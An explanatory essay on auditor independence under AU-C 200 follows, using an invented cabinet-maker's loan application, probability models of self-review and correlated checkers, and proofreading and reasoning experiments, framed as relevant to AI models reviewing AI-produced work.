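# Why external auditors should not audit records they wrote, and what follows for automated review of AI work

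## What an external audit is and what AU-C 200 requires

In an external audit, an accountant from outside an organization examines its accounts and gives a written opinion on whether they are fair under the applicable accounting rules. Lenders, investors and donors rely on accounts they cannot check, and the audit is meant to give them more reason to trust those accounts. Because an audit depends on one party writing the accounts and another checking them, audit rules limit how much auditors may help write the records they will later check. The question of whether the writer and the checker are separate enough now also arises in artificial intelligence, where developers have AI models review work produced by the same model or another one.

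AU-C 200, a section of the U.S. auditing standards, is the basic text on this division of labor for private companies.

### A loan application with three parties

Marlow Cabinets is an invented company that builds kitchen cabinets. It has fourteen employees and an owner-manager, Ruth Marlow, and it wants to borrow $500,000 for a cutting machine. The bank asks for audited accounts for the past year. Ruth Marlow, as the company's management, is the preparer. She produces the accounts and is responsible for them, even if a part-time bookkeeper types them. A local firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) is the auditor. The bank is the user, the party that will base a decision on the accounts.

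The accounts show a profit of $180,000. Repayments would be $110,000 a year, and the bank lends only when a year's profit covers a year's repayments. Suppose the bookkeeper entered a large order in December although the truck left in January, and this added $80,000 to the year's profit. The true profit is $100,000, and the bank would refuse the loan if it knew. Marlow's accounts contain a material misstatement, which is an error or omission, deliberate or not, large enough to change what a user of the accounts would decide.

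Whether an error is material depends on more than its size. If the true profit were $108,000, a $5,000 error would put Marlow over the bank's line, but the same error would not matter if the true profit were $180,000. A practitioner's guide to the standard, *AU-C 200 Overall Objectives of the Independent Auditor* (2018), describes materiality as having both qualitative and quantitative elements. A $300 hotel bill recorded under the wrong heading is also a misstatement, but the auditor has no duty to find it.

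To find the December order, the auditor needs audit evidence, which is the information the auditor bases the opinion on. It includes the company's own accounting records and information from elsewhere, such as the dispatch note, the haulier's invoice and the customer's signature on delivery. Under the standards, the auditor judges evidence by its quantity ("sufficiency") and by its relevance and reliability ("appropriateness"). More evidence may not make up for poor quality, since even ten printouts from Marlow's ledger would show only what the bookkeeper typed.

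No auditor checks everything, so the standards require reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence, before the auditor gives an opinion. The AICPA's *Proposed Preface to Codification of Statements on Auditing Standards* (2008), which accompanied the first draft of AU-C 200, attributes the limits on assurance to the nature of financial reporting, the nature of audit procedures, and the need to finish in reasonable time at reasonable cost. Marlow's accounts illustrate the first limit. A builder owes the company $60,000 and is late in paying, and whether it will pay is a forecast that no document can confirm. Because of these limits, an audit that follows every rule can still miss a material misstatement.

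An audit ends with the audit opinion, the auditor's written conclusion on whether the accounts are fairly stated, in all material respects, under the applicable accounting rules. *International Standard on Auditing 200*, from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), notes that the opinion gives no assurance about the company's future viability or how well management has run it. The bank still has to judge the kitchen cabinet business for itself, but the opinion gives it a reason to think that the figures it starts from are sound.

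### Who issues the standard, and for which audits

The Auditing Standards Board, a senior committee of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), issues AU-C 200 as part of US generally accepted auditing standards (GAAS). According to the preface to the AICPA's 2019 codification, these standards govern audits of "nonissuers", entities not subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 or the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Marlow is a nonissuer. The board based AU-C 200 on its international counterpart, ISA 200, so the two share much of their wording. Audits of US public companies fall under the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the SEC oversees. The PCAOB has consolidated the auditor's general duties in its own standard, AS 1000 (Federal Register, 2024).

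AU-C 200 is part of Statement on Auditing Standards (SAS) 122, a recodification that contains 39 rewritten standards, according to the AICPA (2023). The board has since amended parts of it. SAS 138, one of the later items in the AICPA's *Statements on Auditing Standards*, revised the description of materiality, which now depends on whether there is a substantial likelihood that an error would influence a reasonable user's judgment. SAS 142 replaced the separate standard on audit evidence. *Practitioner's Guide to GAAS 2023* (Flood, 2023) lists accuracy, completeness, authenticity and susceptibility to bias among the things SAS 142 says to weigh in a piece of evidence.

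The most recent of these changes to take effect is the AICPA's *Statement on Auditing Standards 146* (2022), on quality management. It applies to audits of periods beginning on or after December 15, 2025, which for most companies means the accounts for 2026. Its appendix does not amend paragraphs .01 to .A19 of AU-C 200, which include those on management's responsibilities, independence and skepticism. It does change two explanatory paragraphs, replacing "quality control" with "quality management" in .A20 and adjusting a reference in .A32 to information that the firm gathers when it accepts a client. An older guide to AU-C 200 is therefore still usable on independence.

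### What management accepts before the audit begins

GAAS binds auditors but not Ruth Marlow, so AU-C 200 makes the audit conditional on the "premise" that management has acknowledged and understands certain responsibilities. Management is responsible for preparing the accounts and presenting them fairly, and for designing and maintaining the internal controls this requires, such as a rule that nobody records a sale until the goods have left. It is also responsible for giving the auditor the relevant records, any further information the auditor requests, and unrestricted access to the people who have relevant information. IFAC's international rules make management's agreement to these responsibilities a precondition for taking the job.

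Because of this premise, the auditor has someone to question. When the accounts list the builder's $60,000 as money that Marlow will collect, Ruth Marlow is making that claim and has to defend it. The auditor can ask why she believes it, ask for the correspondence, and compare her answer with the builder's payment history. The duty to provide information likewise assumes that someone other than the auditor has the information. If the auditor had kept the ledger and decided that the builder could be relied on to pay, the auditor would have to answer their own questions.

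The premise makes management responsible for the accounts, but it does not require management to write them. According to the guide *AU-C 200 Overall Objectives of the Independent Auditor*, the form and content of the accounts are management's responsibility "even if the auditor prepared them or participated in their preparation". The AICPA's ethics code makes the same distinction. Under its chapter *Nonattest Services*, an auditor who accepts responsibility for the preparation and fair presentation of a client's accounts loses independence, and no safeguard can restore it, but an auditor who only drafts the accounts can stay independent on certain conditions.

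The separation between management and auditor may be real at a company with a finance department, but at Marlow there could be little of it. Ruth Marlow might sign accounts that her auditor drafted and accept responsibility for them in good faith, yet be unable to explain half the entries. The premise that management is responsible for the accounts would be formally met, but the auditor would have made nearly all the accounting judgments and then audited them.

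### Independent, skeptical, and in possession of evidence

Paragraph .15, reproduced in Sawyer Assurance's *AU-C Section 200.15* (2019), states that the "auditor must be independent of the entity" when performing an audit under GAAS, unless GAAS provides otherwise or a law or regulation requires the auditor to accept the engagement and report. Outside those two exceptions, an auditor who is not independent may not issue a report under GAAS.

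In these standards, "must" marks an unconditional requirement, which the auditor has to meet in every case where it applies. "Should" marks a presumptive requirement, from which an auditor may depart in rare circumstances after documenting the reason and the alternative work. Independence is a "must", so an auditor cannot skip it for Marlow and document why other procedures made up for it.

The independence requirement is strict because the bank relies on the auditor's opinion only because it comes from somebody other than Marlow. An auditor who owned a third of the company could still be competent and careful and reach a correct opinion, but that opinion would add little to Ruth Marlow's own word. According to IFAC, independence also protects the auditor's ability to form an opinion free of compromising influences, and makes it easier to be objective and stay skeptical.

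The auditor must also exercise professional skepticism, which the standards define as an attitude that includes a questioning mind, alertness to signs of possible misstatement, and a critical assessment of evidence. In practice, the auditor watches for documents that contradict each other, unusual circumstances, and ways managers could override their own controls. If an auditor has found Ruth Marlow honest for ten years, IFAC allows the auditor to consider that experience, but the auditor still needs persuasive evidence.

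The ledger and the haulier's invoice give different dates for the December order. For an auditor seeing the order for the first time, it is fairly clear how to exercise skepticism, which is to ask why the dates differ. It is less clear how an auditor who made the ledger entry should do so, because that auditor already has an explanation for the date, the one that seemed right at the time.

The same difficulty arises with audit evidence. The AICPA counts as evidence both information that supports management's assertions and information that contradicts them. In some cases the absence of information also counts, such as when management refuses to confirm a point in writing. This definition presupposes that one party makes an assertion and another tests it. The problem is clearest with estimates. Part of the auditor's job is to evaluate the judgments management made in applying the accounting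 rules, so two people should have considered whether the builder will pay. If the auditor set the figure, only one person has considered it, regardless of how much documentation is in the file.

The person who wrote the books knows them best and may spot an oddity that a newcomer would miss. Standard-setters have recognized this advantage in a related setting. According to a passage on one-person audits that the AICPA reprints in SAS 146, a partner who has personally done all the work "will be aware of all material issues", but forming an objective view of the judgments made along the way can present practical problems. For complex or unusual matters, the passage recommends consulting another experienced auditor, even though the lone auditor wrote only the audit file and none of the client's accounts.

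### Independence of mind and independence in appearance

Independence has two parts in these rules. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which writes the standards for government audits, defines independence of mind as the state of mind that lets someone conduct an engagement without influences that compromise professional judgment. Independence in appearance means that no circumstances would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to doubt the auditor's objectivity. Older texts and some current ones call independence of mind "independence in fact".

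The clearest illustration comes from the PCAOB's *AU Section 220 Independence* (1972), which considers an auditor who is also a director of the client. Such a person "might be intellectually honest", but the public would be unlikely to accept him as independent, because he would in effect be auditing decisions he had helped make. The AICPA wrote this standard, and the PCAOB later adopted it for public companies. The PCAOB has since replaced it, and AU-C 200 superseded it for private companies.

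Suppose that auditor also sits on Marlow's board. Last spring she voted to let the builder pay late, and this winter she has to judge whether the builder's $60,000 is collectible. She may be scrupulous about it, and may even overcompensate by writing the debt off. In that case she has independence of mind, but the bank can see only that she sits on the board, not whether she is impartial.

The 1972 text also gives the example of an auditor with a substantial financial interest in the client. An auditor who owns shares gains if the accounts look good. The director's conflict is different because it comes from being a party to the decision she is examining. She would have it even if she served on the board without pay and owned no shares.

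The same standard also explains why the profession's rules are so concerned with appearances. It treats intrinsic independence as a personal quality that objective tests cannot establish, so the rules guard against circumstances that create a presumption of its loss. Such rules will disqualify some auditors who would have judged well. The standard seems to accept this, since it holds that an auditor with a bias toward the client lacks the impartiality on which dependable findings rest, "however excellent his technical proficiency may be". It also calls for impartiality toward creditors as well as management and owners, which in Marlow's case includes the bank.

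Today an auditor could not take the board seat and leave the public to form its own view. *PEEC releases guidance on attest client association* (2025), from the Wisconsin Institute of CPAs, describes a new interpretation in the AICPA code that bars the people it covers, with some exceptions, from any simultaneous employment or association with an audit client. It also bars a firm's partners and professional employees from key positions at those clients. The interpretation takes effect on September 15, 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *PEEC releases guidance on attest client association, simultaneous employment*.

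The standards require competence and evidence as well as independence. An independent auditor who never looked at the dispatch notes would be of no use to the bank. *A Refresher on Auditor Independence* (Bentley, 2026) therefore overstates the case when it calls independence the sole reason that outsiders can confidently rely on a company's accounts. It is more accurate to say that without independence, the bank cannot tell how much the auditor's competence and evidence are worth.

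Modern codes call the director's difficulty a self-review threat, meaning the risk that an auditor will not properly evaluate work or judgments that the auditor or the audit firm supplied earlier. Sawyer Assurance lists it among seven categories of threat to independence from the AICPA's framework, and its example is an auditor who prepared source documents behind the client's accounts. The framework lists self-interest separately, as the threat that arises when the auditor could benefit from an interest in the client. It also lists a "management participation" threat, which arises when an auditor takes on the role of the client's management. A bookkeeping job can easily raise both this threat and the self-review threat.

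A "threat" is a risk, so one can exist even if nobody has yet misjudged anything. An auditor who identifies a threat looks for a safeguard, a measure meant to remove it or reduce it to an acceptable level. Whether the level is acceptable again depends on whether a reasonable third party who knew the facts would conclude that independence was intact. Marlow's own policy of preparing its accounts in-house would count as a safeguard. Giving the audit to a different partner does not by itself remove the threat, because *Nonattest Services* treats an accountant and their firm as one. If a junior at the firm kept Marlow's ledger in the autumn and a partner audits it in the spring, the firm is reviewing its own work.

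### When the auditor is not independent

An auditor who is not independent ordinarily issues no report under GAAS, and Marlow has to find another firm. The form of the report also reflects the need for independence. An older US reporting standard, still available from the PCAOB, lists a title that includes the word "independent" as the first element of an auditor's report.

The exception for legal compulsion applies, for example, when a statute names a particular official as the auditor of a public agency. That official cannot decline because of a past role in the agency's finances. AU-C 705, the standard on modified opinions, then requires a disclaimer, in which the auditor reports not being independent and expresses no opinion on the accounts. The auditor thus complies with the law, and readers know not to rely on the audit. Independent auditors also issue a disclaimer, or withdraw where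 the law allows, when they cannot reach reasonable assurance and a qualified opinion, which is favorable apart from a stated matter, would not be enough.

US standards accept disclosure in place of independence for a compilation, in which an accountant helps management put its figures into the form of financial statements without testing them or giving any assurance that they are right. AR-C 80, the standard for compilations, lets an accountant who is not independent issue the report if it discloses that fact. Disclosure is not enough when the report is meant to add assurance, so an auditor with a conflict cannot give the opinion, disclose the conflict, and let the bank discount it. *Staying Independent While Consulting*, from the California Society of CPAs, lists both audits and reviews among the services that require independence, even though a review gives only limited assurance.

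So a CPA who had kept Marlow's books for years, and had made too many of the decisions to be independent, could still compile its accounts for the loan application. The bank would receive financial statements and a disclosure that the accountant is not independent, but no assurance that the December order belongs in December.

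## How much a check adds when the checker is the author

A clean audit opinion, meaning one without reservations, lowers the probability that the accounts contain a material misstatement, by an amount that depends on the auditor. We can use a few probabilities to calculate how much the bank learns about Marlow Cabinets when an outsider checks the accounts, and how much less it learns when the checker also wrote them.

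### Finding a misstatement and reporting it

An audit report can fail its readers because the auditor gathered too little evidence or left out what they found, according to an article from Stanford's Graduate School of Business (2007). DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, accounts for both failures by defining audit quality as the probability, as the market assesses it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, list this as one of the two most cited definitions. The other, "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality", is broader but doesn't specify anything to calculate.

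Audit quality is d × r, where d, the detection probability, is the chance that the auditor finds a material misstatement that exists, and r is the chance that the auditor reports it once found. Multiplying them is valid even if the same pressures affect both numbers, because r covers only cases in which the auditor has already found a misstatement. An auditor who finds 80% of misstatements and reports 95% of those reports 76% of all misstatements.

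DeAngelo was mostly concerned with r. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) summarizes her argument that a firm that hides a misstatement to please one client may lose its other clients if the truth comes out, so a firm with many clients has more reason to report. A statement to the SEC (2000) adds that such a firm depends less on any single client's fees. Simunic and Stein thought the link between a firm's size and its chance of *discovering* a breach was very vague. This matters when the auditor wrote the records, because a large firm may be willing to report an error in Marlow's books, but that does not help if the accountant who made the entry still thinks it is correct.

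Writing the records could plausibly lower both d and r. The author already has an explanation for the December date, which lowers d. If she notices the mistake, reporting it means telling the client and the bank that her own work was wrong, which lowers r. How far d and r fall has to be measured in experiments on people checking their own work. The loan figures below are invented and only illustrate the calculation.

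### What a clean opinion leaves in doubt

Suppose 1,000 companies like Marlow apply for loans, and the accounts of 100 contain a material misstatement. An outside auditor with d = 0.8 and r = 0.95 reports 76 of them. The other 24 get a clean opinion, as do the 900 companies with sound accounts if the auditor raises no false alarms. The bank therefore sees 924 clean opinions, of which 24, or 2.6%, are on misstated accounts.

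If p is the share of accounts that are wrong before the audit, the chance that accounts are wrong despite a clean opinion is

p(1 − dr) / [p(1 − dr) + (1 − p)]

The numerator is the share of all companies whose misstatement gets past the auditor, and the denominator is the share that get a clean opinion for any reason. Simunic and Stein derive a similar formula from Bayes' rule, but use a single figure for the power of the auditor's tests instead of dr. They defend the assumption about false alarms by arguing that an auditor who sees signs of an error will keep testing and will discover if the signs were misleading. IFAC also treats the risk of condemning sound accounts as "ordinarily insignificant".

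If the person who wrote the books also checks them, with d = 0.3 and r = 0.7, she reports 21 of the 100 misstatements and leaves 79 unreported. As a result, 8.1% of her clean opinions are on misstated accounts, which is only slightly better than the 10% the bank started with.

Whether the difference matters depends on the loan. Suppose the bank gains $4 per $100 lent when the accounts are sound and loses $50 when they are false. On Marlow's $500,000 loan, it would gain $20,000 or lose $250,000.

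| Who checked the accounts | d | r | Chance the accounts are wrong | Bank's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | 10.0% | −$7,000 |
| The author | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.1% | −$1,800 |
| An outsider | 0.8 | 0.95 | 2.6% | +$13,000 |

The bank breaks even when the chance that the accounts are false is 4/54, or 7.4%. It lends when an outsider gives a clean opinion but refuses when the accounts' author gives one, even if the wording is identical.

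The result also depends on p. With these gains and losses, the bank would lend without an audit if fewer than 7.4% of such companies had false accounts. The author's check raises that limit to 9.2%, and the outsider's raises it to 25%. By this measure, the author's check helps only a narrow group of borrowers, those who nearly qualified without an audit.

A starting rate of 10% is probably too high for large American companies. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, find that audit opinions are very accurate and that material misstatements seem to be getting rarer. They estimate the market value lost around disclosures of material restatements, which are corrections to published accounts, at about 0.025% of average market value a year. But restatements reveal only the errors that somebody later found, and these findings may not apply to a client like a fourteen-person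 cabinet maker with one part-time bookkeeper.

### What the bank believes about the auditor

The bank cannot look up d and r. According to Simunic and Stein, users of accounts cannot observe the audit, and a detailed description of the auditor's procedures would not help them much because they have no reason to believe the auditor followed them. They rely on the auditor's reputation instead. The bank therefore has to use its own beliefs about d and r in the formula, which is presumably why DeAngelo's definition uses the market's assessment of the probability.

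If the CPA who kept Marlow's books is exceptional and checks her own entries as well as any outsider would, with d = 0.8 and r = 0.95, the true chance of false accounts after her clean opinion is 2.6%. But the bank knows only that she wrote the books, so it assumes d = 0.3 and r = 0.7, calculates a chance of 8.1%, and refuses the loan. Ruth Marlow has paid for a good audit and has no loan, and the bank has turned down business worth $13,000 to it on average. Even if the bank were certain that d is 0.8, it would still refuse if it doubted the CPA's honesty enough to put r below 0.35.

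Independence in appearance matters in practice. Srivastava, Mock and Turner (2009), in *Bayesian and Belief-Functions Formulas for Auditor Independence Risk Assessment*, note that investors who doubt an auditor's independence will have little confidence in the opinion and are less likely to invest. Their definition of "independence risk" covers threats that compromise the auditor's decisions or could reasonably be expected to. Their model treats a biased opinion as similar to fraud, an intentional misrepresentation. That fits a low r, but it leaves out the author with a low d, who honestly sees nothing wrong.

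After the energy company Enron collapsed, the share prices of other companies that Arthur Andersen audited fell too, as the Stanford GSB article recounts. The collapse didn't change the work Andersen had already done for those companies. Prices fell because investors thought worse of that work. They may well have been right, but they were judging it by what they had learned about the auditor, as Marlow's bank would be.

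Misplaced trust also does damage. In one of Simunic and Stein's examples, half of the accounts are wrong before the audit, and the user expects the auditor to catch 99% of errors. The user then believes that a clean opinion leaves a 1% chance that the accounts are wrong. If the auditor catches only 90% of errors, the chance is 9%.

Instead of refusing the loan, the bank can charge more for it, for instance through a higher interest rate. To break even on the hypothetical loan, it would need to earn about $22,000 if it relied on the author's opinion, compared with $6,700 if it relied on the outsider's. Ruth Marlow would pay the difference, so she has her own reason to want an auditor the bank believes.

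### Whether knowing the books can make up for it

Because the author knows the books best, her d could sometimes be higher than an outsider's. Under the formula, to be as useful as the outsider despite a lower r, she needs a d equal to 0.76 divided by her r.

If the author reports 90% of the misstatements she finds (r = 0.9), she must find 84% of all misstatements to match the outsider, who finds 80%. If r is 0.8, she must find 95%. If r is 0.7, as in the loan example, she would have to find 109%, which is impossible, so even an author who found every misstatement would report fewer than the outsider. Superior knowledge can therefore make up for a slight reluctance to report, but not when r is below 0.76.

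However, an author's check can be useful without being as good as an outsider's. The bank lends whenever dr is above 0.28, so an author with r = 0.7 needs to find more than 40% of misstatements. In the example she found 30%. The bank therefore refused because of a fairly small difference between invented numbers, and someone who thinks authors do better than 30% can reasonably conclude that the bank should lend. It is harder to conclude from this that it makes no difference who does the checking.

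An audit can also use the author's knowledge without asking her for the opinion. She can recheck the ledger before the auditor arrives, and the auditor can question her about it. If her review corrects 21 of the 100 misstatements and the outside auditor then finds 76% of the remaining 79, about 2% of clean opinions are on false accounts, which is better than either could do alone. But this calculation assumes that the errors she missed are no harder for the outsider to find than errors in general.

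### When two checkers miss the same errors

To see how much hangs on that assumption, leave reporting aside and let two checkers each miss a share q of the errors. If one checker's misses tell you nothing about the other's, the chance that both miss an error is q × q. If their misses tend to fall on the same errors, the chance is higher by the covariance of the two misses. For two events with the same probability q, the covariance is ρq(1 − q), where ρ is the correlation between them. The chance that both miss is therefore

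q² + ρq(1 − q)

If each checker misses 20% of errors (q = 0.2), the pair misses 4% when ρ = 0, 12% when ρ = 0.5, and 20% when ρ = 1, which is as many as one checker working alone. The second checker is equally skilled in all three cases, but it catches 80% of the errors the first one missed when ρ = 0, 40% when ρ = 0.5, and none when ρ = 1.

An author rereading her own ledger is a sort of second checker, and her ρ probably depends on the kind of error. If she typed "December" while thinking "January", she has a fair chance of catching it on a second reading. If she mistakenly believes that a sale counts as soon as the customer's order is ready to ship, she will reread the entry and find it correct.

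*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows why having different people work separately is not enough to bring ρ down to zero. Engineers at NASA were considering a safety method for critical software such as flight control. Several teams would write the same program without contact, all the versions would run together, and the system would use the majority answer. If the versions failed independently, a handful of them together would be extremely reliable.

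Eckhardt and Lee defined θ as the share of all programmers who would write a version that fails on a given input, so θ is higher for harder inputs. Two versions by programmers picked at random both fail on an input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this probability equals the square of the average θ, the rate expected from independent failures, plus the variance of θ. The versions therefore fail independently only if the variance is zero, meaning every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications.

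In one example, two coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. Somebody picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Neither coin influences the other, and each lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26 rather than 0.25.

The gap grows when the errors vary more in difficulty. Suppose three quarters of the errors in a set of accounts are easy, and any competent checker misses 5% of them. The other quarter are hard, and any checker misses 65% of them. Each checker then misses 20% of all errors. If two checkers work separately, 10.75% of the errors get past both, nearly three times the 4% expected if their misses were independent. In the earlier formula, ρ is about 0.42. This correlation comes entirely from the differences in difficulty, since the checkers have no contact.

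Eckhardt and Lee had little data on how difficulty varies across inputs, so they assumed a plausible spread. Their average program version failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. The whole system needed seventeen versions to get its failure rate below one in a billion, but five would have been enough if versions failed independently. They also found that on inputs where most programmers go wrong, adding versions makes a majority vote worse. An audit avoids this last problem if one checker's finding is enough to stop a clean opinion.

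In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues extend the idea from writing programs to finding faults in them, which is closer to auditing. Repeating one fault-finding procedure does not give independent chances of success, and they show that assuming independence always makes the result look too good. The same reasoning seems to apply to an author who checks the ledger twice in the same way.

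A second checker can still help. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reports clear evidence that diverse versions of a program are somewhat more reliable than a single version, though researchers disagree about how much. Eckhardt and Lee allow for the possibility that a particular pair with different blind spots fails together less often than it would if failures were independent. They also doubted that a single correlation could describe how two programs fail together, since the chance of a shared failure varies with the input. The same caution applies to ρ here, and to the correlations that researchers have since measured between AI models. Even when the average correlation is moderate, there may be a class of errors that both checkers nearly always miss.

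### Multiplying risks that have the same cause

Auditors have a multiplication of their own, the audit risk formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

In IFAC's definitions, inherent risk is how prone an item is to material misstatement before any controls. Control risk is the risk that the company's own controls neither prevent the misstatement nor catch it in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures miss it. Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, works through a case with an inherent risk of 0.25, a control risk of 0.30 and procedures that together miss 10% of the remaining misstatements. The audit risk is 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.0075, or 0.75%.

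In the audit risk formula, inherent risk times control risk is roughly the p of the loan example, and detection risk is 1 − d. The formula has no equivalent of r. IFAC defines audit risk as the risk of an inappropriate opinion on materially misstated accounts. That should include opinions from auditors who knew about the misstatement, but the formula assumes that auditors report what they find.

Leslie objected instead that the product gives the share of all audits that end with an undetected misstatement, while the bank wants to know the share of clean opinions that are wrong. With an inherent risk of 0.75 and the other figures unchanged, the product is 2.25%. But only 25% of the accounts were sound, so 8.26% of the clean opinions are wrong. Leslie recommended dividing the product by the chance of a clean opinion, as in the formula for the loan.

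The formula has a further weakness that bears directly on authorship, which is that multiplying the risks goes wrong when the auditor assesses each one on its own. Multiplying is legitimate if the auditor assesses each risk on the assumption that the earlier defenses have already failed. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard on audit sampling, presents a version of the formula with detection risk split in two. It warns that the model does not include every factor, yet it calls the components "independent risks".

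The Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000) gives the example of two firms with identical controls, one of them inherently riskier. The same controls are more likely to let a misstatement through at the riskier firm, so its control risk should be higher too. A single cause, such as aggressive management, can raise both risks. Auditors seem to allow for this. In *Research Summary 2*, Messier and Austen (2000) gave eight cases to 124 senior auditors and managers, whose assessments of inherent risk and control risk rose and fell together.

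Those auditors were allowing for something they could see in the client, which is much easier than allowing for a misunderstanding of their own. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 200 of 1,000 companies would have a misstatement without controls, a monthly comparison of sales with dispatch notes catches half of those, and an outside auditor misses 20% of the rest. The audit risk is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 2%, which is 20 companies.

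Suppose one accountant does both the monthly comparison and the audit. She missed 100 misstatements in the monthly comparisons, 50 because she was rushing and 50 because she is wrong about when a sale counts. At the audit, she catches the first kind at the usual rate and misses 10. She misses all 50 of the second kind because they still look right to her. That makes 60 missed in total and an audit risk of 6%, three times what the formula gives. Her detection probability is 0.4 instead of the outsider's 0.8, though she is just as careful and honest.

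She may also test less, because auditors use the formula to decide how much testing to do. In an example from the PCAOB standard, the target for audit risk is 5%, inherent risk is at its maximum of 1, control risk is 0.5, and plausibility checks on the figures would miss 30% of misstatements. The detailed tests may then miss up to 33%. Suppose the accountant chose 0.5 because she trusts a control she runs herself, but the control catches nothing. To meet the 5% target, her tests could miss no more than about 17%. With the tests she planned, the audit risk is 10%, but she has recorded it as 5% in her working papers.

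## Why people misjudge work they produced

Authors can overlook an error in their own work for at least three reasons. They may still hold the misunderstanding that caused it, they may read what they meant to write instead of what they wrote, or they may want the work to be right. Psychologists have run experiments relevant to all three, mostly outside accounting, and the results don't support a rule that authors always miss more errors than other people do.

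### Three ways to miss one entry

Suppose the CPA who will audit Marlow Cabinets also keeps its ledger. She wrote the journal entry (the line in the ledger that records a transaction) for the large order and dated it December, although the order shipped in January.

She may have misunderstood the rule and think a sale counts once the cabinets are ready to ship. If so, she will not see the January date on the dispatch note as a problem during the audit.

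Or she knew the rule, meant to enter January, and typed the wrong month. When she rereads the entry the next day, she remembers dating it correctly and reads the month as January.

Or she knows the rule and sees the date, but she also has an email in which the customer offers to treat the cabinets as his from December 30. An accountant with no stake might well decide the email is too little evidence. But she has already told Ruth Marlow that it was a good year, and she finds the email convincing.

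These errors need different remedies. A refresher course would correct the misunderstanding and a few weeks' delay might expose the typing slip, but neither would fix both. Nor would either help much with the email, since she already knows the rule and has read the documents. A second accountant could catch all three errors, unless they share her misunderstanding.

### Reading what was meant

Psychologists have studied something close to the typing slip in proofreading. *Automaticity as a Hidden Cost of Expertise* (Burgoyne, 2019) describes an experiment by Daneman and Stainton (1993) in which students spent 30 minutes writing a short essay on student life. Some then proofread their own essay. Others proofread another student's essay, either seeing it for the first time or having already read a clean copy three times. The researchers had added errors to all the essays and told the students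 so.

Students who proofread their own essay found 20% fewer errors than students who had read somebody else's essay beforehand. They also did worse than students seeing an essay for the first time.

Familiarity alone does not explain this, because students who had already read a clean copy of somebody else's essay found 7% more errors than those who had not. Earlier experiments by Levy, which Burgoyne also reviews, found a similar benefit, perhaps because readers who already know what a passage means can pay more attention to the words. Daneman and Stainton's explanation was that authors know their own text too well, so they take in an occasional word and fill in the rest from memory.

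In a second experiment, the students waited two weeks and then proofread their own essays as accurately as a familiar essay by someone else. So the handicap seems to come from a fresh memory of the text rather than from authorship. If the same holds for ledgers, a CPA who mistyped a date in December has a fair chance of noticing it in March, but is more likely to miss a slip in adjustments she made the day before the audit.

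Even the short-term effect is uncertain. In two experiments, Burgoyne found no statistically reliable disadvantage for authors. In *Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?*, 36 people searched for a target letter in their own essay and in a stranger's, and they missed fewer letters in their own. Searching for a letter is different from searching for a mistake, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that authors barely look at the page.

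These proofreading experiments test the effect of authorship itself, since the students had no side to take and nothing to gain from missing an error. But Daneman and Stainton inserted the errors into text the students had written, so their experiment could not show what happens when an author rereads a sentence that is wrong because the author believed something false.

### Judging one's own reasoning

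Recording the December sale also requires reasoning about when a sale counts. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested how people judge their own reasoning by having them review it without knowing it was theirs.

Researchers gave 237 Americans, recruited online, five short logic puzzles. For each puzzle, the participants picked one of five answers and wrote down a reason. They then saw the puzzles again, each with a reminder of their own answer and with an answer and argument from "another participant", and they could change their minds. For one puzzle, the researchers replaced the participant's answer in the reminder with one they had not given, and presented the participant's own answer and argument as the other participant's.

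About half of the participants (53%) later reported noticing the switch, and the researchers excluded their results. The rest rejected their own argument 56% of the time. They were also fairly discerning, rejecting 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones.

A second experiment, with 174 people, showed how little participants had checked their own reasoning when they produced it. They first gave a quick answer to each puzzle, then had to justify it and could change it. On the puzzle that the researchers would later switch, only 23 of 164 people changed their answer, and they were about as likely to abandon a right answer (13%) as a wrong one (17%). People who missed the switch later evaluated their own arguments believing they were a stranger's, and rejected 69% of those for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones.

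Many of these people therefore knew enough to reject a bad argument but did not apply that knowledge to their own. Others kept their original misunderstanding even when they thought they were checking somebody else's work. Among those who missed the switch and had answered wrongly, roughly a third accepted their bad argument again (22 of 64 in the first experiment and 15 of 49 in the second).

Discover magazine raised the possibility that some people missed the switch because they were not paying much attention to the puzzles or to their own answers. Those who noticed the switch tended to do better on the puzzles, so the results describe the weaker half of the sample. Participants who had answered wrongly also had help that the CPA lacks when she rereads her entry. They were shown the right answer as if it were their own, so they only had to choose between that answer and a bad argument against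 it.

A more important complication for auditing is that the switch hid who had written the argument and also led people to believe they disagreed with it. Trouche and colleagues think disagreement explains much of the effect, and that people are just as easygoing about a stranger's argument when they like its conclusion. If so, an outside auditor who starts out thinking that Marlow had a good year may have no more reason to disagree with the December order than its author does, and may examine it little better.

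### When the checker has taken a side

The CPA who finds the customer's email convincing prefers one answer. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether such a preference affects professional auditors. They gave 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms five hypothetical cases that the accounting rules did not settle, such as whether to record revenue now or later. Half read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor considering buying into it.

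Auditors in the first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, and those in the second group 21%. The difference was statistically significant, but not by much (p = 0.037). A second measure, the values the auditors themselves thought correct, differed in the same direction but not significantly. The auditors' years of experience did not affect the results.

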